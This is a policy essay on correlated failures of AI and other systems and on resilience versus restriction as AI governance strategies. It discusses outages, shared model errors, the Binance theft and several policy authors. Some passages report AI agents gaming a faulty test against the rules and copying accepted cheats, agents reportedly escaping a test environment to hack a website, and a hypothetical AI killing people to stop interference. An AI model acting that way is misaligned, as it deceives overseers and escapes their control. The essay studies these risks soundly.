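*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. Tully and colleagues could measure this because they were already scanning the hospitals' public internet addresses every few hours to detect ransomware attacks. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two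 days. The scans only observed the hospitals from outside, so they couldn't show how well staff coped or whether patients came to harm. The hospitals had installed CrowdStrike's software to protect themselves, and it was probably a sensible purchase for each hospital individually.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Grok's developer confirmed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners", while OpenAI reported a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. Public information did not establish whether the outages had a common cause. A firm that paid for all three services as backups could still have lost them together, and it had no easy way to check beforehand whether they depended on the same machines.

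Disruptions also seem to be getting more frequent. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that the analytics company Ookla counted 51 days of major disruption across four AI services in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Ookla counted a day as major if users filed more than ten times the service's median number of complaints for the whole period, so a service that gained users quickly would pass that threshold more easily towards the end.

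### Different models, same mistakes

An outage is easier to notice than a wrong output. If a model misreads a scan, the hospital stays open, and so do neighbouring hospitals whose models make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often than others did, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

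Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%, and if they all used the same model it would be 75%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable and rightly rejected by every firm, but applying to another firm does little to help someone whom the models misjudge.

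Correlation also weakens panels of models that check one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 votes. More judges would barely help, since the formula never exceeds 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to do so on fewer than one. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a "wrong" model sometimes sided with a sizeable minority. Human annotators on the same material were still worth 5.8 votes.

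The failure rate of each tool and the correlation between each pair don't determine how often all the tools fail together. For example, the failures of three tools might depend on two fair coin tosses. Tool A fails if the first coin lands heads, tool B fails if the second does, and tool C fails if the coins match. Each tool fails half the time, no pair is correlated, and all three fail together a quarter of the time. If C instead fails when the coins differ, the individual rates and the correlations stay the same, but the three tools never all fail together.

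Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. Of 330 mathematics problems, every model got 17 wrong, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. Seventeen cases is a small number, and an error in the answer key would look just like a mistake shared by every model. The result is still worrying because it suggests that comparing systems two at a time may underestimate the risk of total failure.

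### Tight coupling and the Binance theft

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) how small faults combine into large ones. He studied systems whose parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand. These systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light suggested it had closed, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling the reactor needed. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare. He also warned that extra safety devices can add new interactions. Critics replied that some complex and tightly coupled operations, such as aircraft carriers, have good safety records. RAND, a research organisation,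 has since applied Perrow's argument to national AI strategy.

The theft of $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 involved hidden connections and great speed. According to Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, it started in June, when an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team that builds its wallets. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and an "assignment" that contained malicious code. On 20 October they used one of Binance's own AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers.

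Nine days later, the thieves got into the wallet software. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that they first took almost $400 million, then $1.4 billion in bitcoin, then the rest in some 50 further transactions. Binance lost time because it had to work out how to revoke their access during the attack. It had already stopped 57 other North Korean attempts that year. The FBI blames North Korea for this attack too, but North Korea denies it.

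People disagree about how much AI mattered. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told an interviewer that AI "is just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, finds no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but thinks its speed suggests that the hackers used AI to improve their methods. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post that the victim's AI tool was the only new element and that no other step required a model (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*).

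Segal's reading fits the public record better. Speed is weak evidence of AI because ordinary scripts can also move money quickly, though the hackers may have used AI in ways that left no trace. Whether they did matters less for Binance's resilience than the fact that an internal tool gave an intruder on one engineer's computer a route to other computers.

The exchange itself survived. Other companies froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. Roberts reports that customers could withdraw major currencies again within two days and that Binance covered part of the loss from reserve funds.

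### Agents that copy one another

The Binance intruders had to work their way from one machine to the next, but AI agents that share their work can spread a fault without an intruder. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

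Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone, which is the rate a company would have measured if it had tested its agents one at a time. Vaid then let agents read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among those that saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it went on to cheat. Agents seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission, and the code itself gives them a working method. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted.

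Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments, because Vaid did not assign most of the cheating neighbours at random.

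The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and no task could be finished honestly, which made cheating unusually tempting. The results show that copying can turn a rare fault into a common one, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

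### Losing the human fallback

Many technical failures don't interrupt service because people can take over the work. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals often prepare poorly for working without their computers, and that medical errors become more likely during such downtime. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint article on the CrowdStrike outage, reports that downtime after a successful cyberattack averages more than 24 days, at a cost of $10 million.

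AI could weaken this fallback by becoming more reliable, because staff would get less practice at working without it. As an invented example, suppose a tool fails on 1% of days and staff can cover for it 95% of the time, so patients lose the service on 0.05% of days. A new version fails on only 0.1% of days, which reduces staff practice from three or four days a year to one day in almost three years. If staff can now cover only half the failures, patients still lose the service on 0.05% of days. How fast skills fade will vary from job to job, but hospitals that adopt the same tool in the same year would lose the same skills together, and could no longer borrow skilled staff from one another.

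### What the remedies cost

Slack means spare capacity. Each of the five hospitals could treat ten more patients by filling 90 beds instead of 80. With separate tools, the number of patients who go without a bed for a day would then rise from 36 a year to about 930. With one shared model, it would rise only from 1,460 to about 1,640. Spare beds therefore protect very well against separate failures but poorly against shared ones. They also cost money every day, and a manager who plans for expected demand will be tempted to cut them.

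Modularity means dividing a system into parts with few links between them, so that a fault stays where it starts. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 26% of agents when neighbours were mostly linked to one another and 34% when the links were random, though the experiment was too small to show whether the difference was real. Segal recommends that engineers run unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. Modularity makes systems less convenient. Hospitals that keep their records separate limit the damage from a break-in, but a doctor may then be unable to see a test result from another hospital.

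Staff need to practice the manual fallback. A day-long monthly drill would switch the admissions tool off for 12 days a year to prepare for the three or four days when it fails. That isn't worthwhile if staff work much more slowly on paper and the other hospitals have room. It makes more sense if the tool is likely to fail at all five hospitals at once.

Diversity, or using different systems for the same job, is the obvious answer to a shared model, but it doesn't always help. If two systems have the same error rate p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they are both wrong with probability

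p² + ρp(1 − p)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies a general version of this formula to pairs drawn from 15 models. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

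The formula helps explain why. At an error rate of 30%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 16.6% to 14.5%. Halving the error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces them to 6.8%. At an error rate of 1%, the same drop in correlation removes over a quarter of joint errors, because shared causes account for almost all of them. Diversity therefore prevents a larger share of joint errors among systems that rarely fail.

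It can also mean settling for worse systems. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best single model was right 84% of the time and the panel of nine only 78%. If one hospital uses the best admissions tool, which fails on 1% of days, and the other four use rivals that fail on 2%, there will be 80% more closures on average than if all five used the best tool. The region might accept that to avoid all five closing together, but patients would notice the extra closures every year.

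Diversity also widens the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can try to get in. Suppose each tool has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that thieves can exploit, and any of the tools gives access to a common patient database. The thieves have a 2% chance of a way in if the hospitals share one tool, and a 9.6% chance if they use five different tools. But diversity makes it much harder to close every hospital, because an attacker would have to find flaws in all five tools instead of one. Whether diversity makes the region safer depends on which of these attacks is the greater threat.

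Different systems are also harder to coordinate. After the CrowdStrike update, technicians everywhere faced the same problem and could follow the same instructions. Tools from five suppliers would need five sets of instructions, and nurses who moved between hospitals would have to learn a new tool each time. The region could reduce these problems by standardising the format of its records and letting each hospital choose its own tool, though every hospital would then depend on that format.

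## The case for making resilience the central aim

Spare capacity, drills and backup systems cost money whether or not anything goes wrong. A government that pays for them has less to spend on preventing harm, so it needs a reason to put resilience first. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave such a reason decades ago, in arguments about nuclear power, chemicals and medical drugs.

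### Safety by trial and error

In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written a few days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) argued that people learn what is safe by making mistakes and correcting them. He denied that the accident showed a need to eliminate risk. In his view, a rule that allows nothing new until someone proves it harmless would end this learning, and would have ruled out the steam engine. Such proof also takes a great deal of resources, because the dangers people can imagine are endless compared with those that have occurred. Resources spent on all of these imagined dangers are then unavailable for dealing with an unexpected one.

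He developed this into a choice between two strategies in his 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*. In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he defined anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, for example by banning a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they appear. His example was a biomedical industry that can create new drugs for new diseases. Anticipation is the better strategy only if people know what is coming, when it will come, how to stop it and how much effort that takes, and act on what they know.

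The case for resilience weakens as forecasts improve and as more of the harm becomes irreversible. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government can spend its budget either on preventing the dangers it forecasts or on a general ability to respond. Prevention stops all the damage from forecast dangers but no other damage, while response halves the damage from any danger. If the forecast covers 30% of future damage, prevention avoids 30% and response avoids 50%. Prevention is better only if the forecast covers more than half. But if a quarter of the damage is irreversible, response avoids only 37.5%, and prevention is better once the forecast covers more than that.

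Wildavsky wanted a balance between anticipation and resilience. He wrote in 1979 that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's capacity to respond, and that society should still guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's book, Short (1990) writes that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where the predictability of change and the knowledge of what to do are both high. If either is low, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation.

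His evidence was that rich societies, which take many risks with new technology, live longer and suffer fewer injuries at work than poor ones. Katzman (1988), in a review also titled *Searching for Safety*, agreed that this was true on average but noted that people in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. Short objected that governments had helped make societies safer by monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation. These societies used both regulation and trial and error, so we can't tell from their safety record how much each contributed.

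Short also asked who bears the errors. Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" holds that a system stays safe as a whole only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. A bank's investors may accept this, but it is harder to justify to a patient whose hospital was one of the parts that failed. Wildavsky acknowledged that he was concerned with total benefits and harms and said little about their distribution. He also relied on backups and competition to keep any single failure small, which wouldn't work for hospitals that all use the same AI model.

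### A fourth tool for new technologies

Two legal scholars at Arizona State University brought Wildavsky's approach into the governance of emerging technology. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, sorted the available tools by whether they act before or after harm and whether they let a technology go ahead:

| Tool | When it acts | Effect on the technology | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Permissive | A new chemical |
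| Precaution | Before harm | Prohibitive | Altering a flu virus to make it more contagious |
| Liability | After harm | Prohibitive | An accident with a self-driving car |
| Resilience | After harm | Permissive | Artificial intelligence |

Risk analysis works well for a new chemical because laboratories can test it and compare it with similar ones. It works poorly when nobody has data on comparable cases or knows what to measure. Precaution responds to that uncertainty by keeping the technology off the market, but society then loses the technology's benefits, including any gains in safety. Liability requires a victim to prove who caused the harm. Marchant and Stevens give the example of someone whose lungs were damaged by carbon nanotubes, tiny fibres that many companies make or use. The illness might take decades to appear, and by then the company responsible might no longer exist.

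Resilience avoids some of these problems because it responds to harms that have already happened, but it still takes preparation. Marchant and Stevens distinguish procedural measures, which help officials notice trouble and change course, from substantive ones, which limit the damage. Procedural measures include monitoring products after release and writing laws that expire unless legislators renew them. Substantive measures include stockpiles, product recalls, redundant systems and "kill switches" that disable a harmful technology.

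They recommend combining all four tools, with more precaution where harm could be irreversible. They put AI under resilience because they considered the danger from superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up AI's benefits. They made that judgement five years before ChatGPT was released, and it needs more defence now. The kill switch also fits AI less well than it did in 2017. A company can turn off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can turn off every copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

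### Why restrictions would have to tighten

Kapoor and Narayanan took up this work in their two essays for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the customer is a marketer or a criminal, because the harm comes from how someone combines many innocent tasks. A developer could give the model more context by letting it read customers' private data, but that would create new opportunities for theft. The main defences therefore have to be outside the model, where attackers use what it produces.

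This argument works well for phishing but is less convincing for requests that have few innocent purposes, such as detailed help with making a virus more contagious, where refusing does the public little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to refuse can slow down casual attackers.

Nonproliferation, which means restricting who can build or obtain powerful AI, is the obvious alternative. Supporters of resilience object that it depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons had one that was hard to get around, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but enforcement still took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and the methods for building it are widely known. If a thief leaks a model's weights or someone finds a much cheaper way to train one, a country that relied on restriction has little else to protect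 it. Restriction also leaves fewer models in use, so more products share the same flaws. Computer worms exploited this kind of uniformity in the 2000s, when a large number of machines ran Windows.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If so, restricting the best models delays wider access to their capabilities by only months, and the sensible use of that time is to prepare. A government that wanted to keep a capability from criminals permanently would have to license developers, then restrict open-weight models, then limit access to capable models that companies sell as an online service. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would also control the movement of researchers between countries. They expect the next powerful digital technology to bring the same demands for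 restriction.

The pressure to keep tightening restrictions comes from trying to deny access permanently. A government that only wants to give defenders a head start can stop much earlier, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing models before release could help if it gives defenders time. Their objection is therefore much stronger against restriction as the main policy than against restriction as a delay.

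They argue that resilience works no matter where the threat comes from. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous one whether the customer got the design from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague. Better screening would be worth having even if AI gave terrorists no help. This matters to them because they see no sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. They want policies that people with very different expectations can accept, and that remain useful if their own view of AI is wrong.

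Three of their four groups of resilience policies meet this standard:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building knowledge and skill, for example through research on risks and technical expertise in government.
- Practical defences, such as early warning systems, reporting of incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

The remaining policies are promoting competition through open model releases, making AI widely available for defence, and dividing oversight among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice is reasonable for regulators, since a legislature can reorganise them later, but much less reassuring for open models, because nobody can recall the weights after release.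 The argument that their policies help in every future supports most of their programme but not this part.

### Three marks of extraordinary intervention

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson published an essay on whether AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan replied because they took him to support "extraordinary" government action, including bans on releasing some products. He hadn't defined the term precisely, so they proposed three marks of their own:

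- The government acts on harm it expects, without evidence that the harm has occurred.
- The restrictions fall on people who are not directly responsible, such as the makers of a tool that criminals might misuse.
- The government bypasses its normal procedures, for instance by emergency declaration or executive order.

The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. The first mark counts for more when a less restrictive alternative exists. An emergency order that stopped a company from releasing a model because officials feared misuse would have all three. Kapoor and Narayanan regard American export controls on AI chips as fairly modest, since countries often restrict sales of sensitive goods.

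Their examples come mostly from computing. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring backdoors so that it could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

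The encryption case shows how much harm a mistaken restriction could have done. It is weaker evidence about AI models that can be used for attack as well as defense, because encryption mainly protects its users. A closer match is fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, which reveals flaws that attackers could exploit. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and for years fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because a company has better access to its own software than an outsider has.

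Fuzzers are superhuman at finding software flaws, and Kapoor and Narayanan infer that society has already absorbed them without extraordinary intervention. They ask why language models should be different. One reason is that a fuzzer usually only finds the flaw and a person must work out how to exploit it, whereas an AI agent may be able to do both. Another is that finding a flaw helps defenders only if they repair it. Large software companies have staff for this, but Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places at real risk. They also concede that the earlier transition was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action might have reduced the damage.

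### Abilities that nobody predicted

Thompson agrees with much of their view. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he calls their first essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI and notes that American growth and unemployment still looked ordinary. His doubt is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. He contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but didn't turn themselves into more advanced machines. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave recursive self-improvement a 60% chance of arriving by 2028.

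According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he also argues that AI is abnormal because its abilities emerge without its developers expecting them. A later incident supports this argument. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), Thompson describes podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's analysis of OpenAI agents that coordinated to break out of their test environment and hack Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

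Because the abilities of new AI models are unpredictable, Wildavsky's argument for resilience works against bans on specific dangers, but much less well against a general delay. If nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, nobody can list the abilities to prohibit, and Wildavsky's conditions for anticipation are not met. But some precautions, including a general delay, don't need such a list. A developer that holds back a new model for six months delays all of its abilities, including the ones nobody has noticed. The better objection to a general delay is that it also holds back useful abilities and does nothing about models that other developers release.

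Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved some way towards Thompson on self-improvement. In November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. The three still think the pace at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society.

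Kapoor and colleagues now favour a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is only one part. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it "must become central". Neglect is a good reason to spend the next dollar on resilience, because the cheapest improvements are probably still available, but it doesn't show that resilience should stay central once governments have made them. The case for keeping it central depends on their earlier claims that restriction won't last and that defences outside the model will work.

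Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in their reply to Thompson that attackers don't have to wait for institutions to change. Slow adoption is why Kapoor and Narayanan doubt a rapid economic transformation, and it may protect jobs from sudden disruption, but it also makes resilience harder to build. A hospital that takes five years to update its software is an easier target during those years.

### Who would do the work

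Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their programme is hard to put into practice because resilience needs many decision-makers to cooperate. A government has to pass laws, find money, coordinate its agencies, build warning systems and get information quickly to thousands of organisations. They don't think the US federal government is good at this, and they blame decades of accumulating procedures and opportunities to veto. When they wrote, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules and audits.

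Restriction looks easier than resilience. The president can act alone by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the executive powers over industry. The burden also falls on the companies that create the risk, which many people find fair. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather repair ordinary policymaking, because every later technology will need it too.

That may be right over twenty years, but a government choosing now has to compare the resilience it could deliver with the restrictions it could enforce. Poor administration would leave some hospitals without defences and let models leak past a licensing system. The hospitals that did improve would still be protected, however, whereas one leak can defeat a licensing system for everyone. This is probably the best reply available to Kapoor and Narayanan, but it depends on partial progress being useful. Half-finished defences help little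 if attackers can choose the weakest hospital and reach the others through it.

Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience partly because it imposes no costs on AI companies. Schools, hospitals and taxpayers would then pay for protection against risks that the companies helped to create, which is close to Short's complaint about Wildavsky. A government could correct this by taxing AI companies, as the 2025 essay already suggests doing to support journalism and the arts.

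### Net benefit as a national advantage

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that a government that won't build resilience for safety's sake might do it to compete. The "pentathlon" is a set of five contests between countries: to develop the most advanced AI, to adopt it across the economy, to dominate the global market for it, to gain military power from it, and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Jackson describes the development of advanced AI as a sprint and its use afterwards as a marathon. Countries collect the benefits over many years, and they suffer accidents, misuse and disruption over the same years. Success therefore depends on the net benefit, which is also the standard Wildavsky wanted for judging risks.

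Following Perrow's account of normal accidents, Jackson assumes that some failures will happen despite efforts to prevent them. He describes four possible futures by analogy with fire. All four assume large benefits from AI and differ only in its costs:

1. Small fires break out occasionally. Most affect a single firm, and the benefits far exceed the costs.
2. Fires are larger or more frequent. Failures may cascade through infrastructure, and the benefits only modestly exceed the costs.
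3. Wildfires spread through whole industries or countries, and the costs slightly exceed the benefits.
4. In a firestorm, destructive incidents hit countries again and again. The costs greatly exceed the benefits, though humanity survives.

Jackson then compares the winner of the sprint with a runner-up that gets the same technology later but has 5% lower costs from accidents. In the second future, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner. In the third, the winner's losses grow while the runner-up makes a small gain.

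How much this proves depends on the size of the costs, as some invented figures show. Let AI bring each country benefits of 100 a year, and let the runner-up start five years late:

| Future | Winner's yearly cost | Winner's yearly net | Runner-up's yearly net | Runner-up's total is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fires | 10 | 90 | 90.5 | After 905 years |
| Larger fires | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After 16 years |
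| Wildfires | 104 | −4 | 1.2 | From the start |
| Firestorm | 200 | −100 | −90 | From the start |

A 5% saving matters a lot when costs nearly equal benefits and hardly at all when costs are small. In the wildfire future, it produces a gain only if the winner's costs are below about 105, since 95% of anything higher is still more than 100. The saving also has to exceed what the country spends to achieve it. In this example, the saving is worth 4.5 a year with larger fires and only 0.5 with small ones.

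The runner-up leads "from the start" in the last two rows because Jackson assumes, for his illustration, that AI does a country no harm until the country adopts it. But he expects the opposite in a world of wildfires, where damage crosses borders and hits countries that gained nothing from AI. That would reduce the advantage of starting late but give those countries a stronger reason to protect themselves.

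The comparison also assumes the runner-up can get the same technology. If self-improving AI gave the first country a lasting lead, as Thompson fears, smaller losses from accidents might never close the gap. Jackson sets aside such extreme outcomes, along with human extinction, and says he is not arguing against prevention. He therefore supports a large role for resilience in the futures between abundance and catastrophe, but does not show that it should come first in all of them.

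His proposals are mostly "firebreaks", measures that stop an incident from spreading. Someone who lets an AI agent manage their money can keep a second account that the agent can't reach. A firm can cap the number of orders an agent may place in an hour, so that one mistake doesn't lead to thousands of orders. Data centre operators can develop ways to shut down one customer's misbehaving system without turning off everyone else's. Local officials can find out in advance whether they have the legal authority to cut off a facility whose AI is disrupting the power supply. Few of these measures require knowing whether a criminal, a foreign state or a faulty agent started the incident.

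National advantage doesn't automatically give each firm a reason to act. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, researchers worried that businesses would underinvest in security because a careless partner could still expose them to harm. Jackson expects the same problem with AI. A firm that limits its own agents protects its suppliers and customers as well as itself, but it pays the full cost and remains exposed to every connected firm that doesn't limit its agents. He suggests that businesses could agree to act together, or that regional or national governments could take the lead, which would again require the kind of coordination that Kapoor and Narayanan find lacking in Washington.

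## The case for resilience as one layer of defence

Many researchers agree that society needs better defences against AI, but they treat resilience as one protective layer among several, not as the main aim of policy. For example, a company trains its model not to help anyone design a virus, a DNA supplier screens orders in case the training fails, and hospitals prepare for an outbreak in case the screening fails too. Bengio and colleagues want this last kind of layer because safeguards on a model may stop working once people use it, and because some harms come from interactions between systems that no single developer controls.

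### Multiplying the chances of failure

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, proposed a simple model of layered defence. It applies to any threat to human survival, such as an asteroid or an engineered virus. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe for humanity to recover. The chance that a threat causes extinction is

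p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response fails once prevention has failed, and e is the chance that resilience fails once the other two have. "Resilience" has a narrower meaning here than in AI policy, where it would also cover most of the response layer, such as keeping hospitals open during an epidemic.

If c is 0.1, g is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the risk is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%. Halving any of the three chances reduces it to 0.5%. The same absolute cut has more effect on a smaller chance. Lowering c by 0.05 halves the risk, but lowering e by 0.05 only reduces it to 0.9%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which chance they can halve the most times with a given budget.

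The answer depends on cost. In an invented example, the first halving costs $1 billion for resilience, $2 billion for response and $4 billion for prevention. Each further halving of the same chance costs twice as much as the one before, because planners make the cheapest improvements first.

| Budget | Halvings of e (resilience) | Halvings of g (response) | Halvings of c (prevention) | Remaining risk |
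|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| $5 billion | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.125% |
| $17 billion | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.016% |

A government that spent the whole $17 billion on resilience could halve the risk only four times, which would leave it at 0.06%, four times as high. With $1 billion, however, it should put everything into one layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that defence in depth tends to be best only for those who can spend a lot. Even with a large budget, it may be best to spend nothing on some layers. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global almost at once, so g is close to 1 and very hard to reduce. The money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

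Supporters of this view, including Bernardi and colleagues, often call resilience a "complement" to measures on AI models, meaning that it covers cases those measures miss. In economics, two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. By that definition, the layers in the product model are substitutes. When c is 0.1, halving e removes half a percentage point of risk, but if better prevention has already reduced c to 0.01, halving e removes only a twentieth of a point. A government with excellent prevention therefore has less reason to pay for resilience, but it can do without resilience only if prevention almost never fails.

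### When one cause defeats every layer

The formula is exact even if the layers tend to fail together, because g and e are the chances of failure given that the earlier layers have failed. Estimating each layer's failure rate separately and then multiplying the rates would be a mistake, because it ignores any cause of failure that the layers share, as it would for hospitals that use the same admissions tool.

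A capable, hostile AI could cause all three layers of defence to fail. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe an AI agent that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. Prevention fails because nobody foresaw the danger. Response fails because the damage grows in a few large steps, which leaves few chances to intervene. Resilience may fail because the agent can anticipate the survivors' plans and act against them.

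Let q be the chance of such an event, and assume that it defeats all three layers. The total risk becomes

p = q + (1 − q) × c × g × e

With q at 1% and the other numbers as before, the total is about 2%. Halving g reduces it only to about 1.5%, and lowering the three ordinary chances can never bring it below 1%. A much smaller q also matters once the ordinary defences are good. If q is 0.1%, the $17 billion plan cuts the total from about 1.1% to 0.12%, and hostile AI accounts for more than four fifths of what remains.

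A shared cause can be mundane. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights there, and the congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway, which airports normally avoid for safety.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, recommend choosing layers that fail under different conditions, even if some of them are less reliable. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a second safeguard fails only 5% of the time overall, but 40% of the time when the first has failed, both fail in 4% of cases. If the second instead fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, both fail in only 2% of cases. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems act as people intend with seven conditions that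 might defeat them. They judged that the techniques companies can adopt most cheaply share almost all of these weaknesses. They call the analysis exploratory because it rests on argument rather than experiments.

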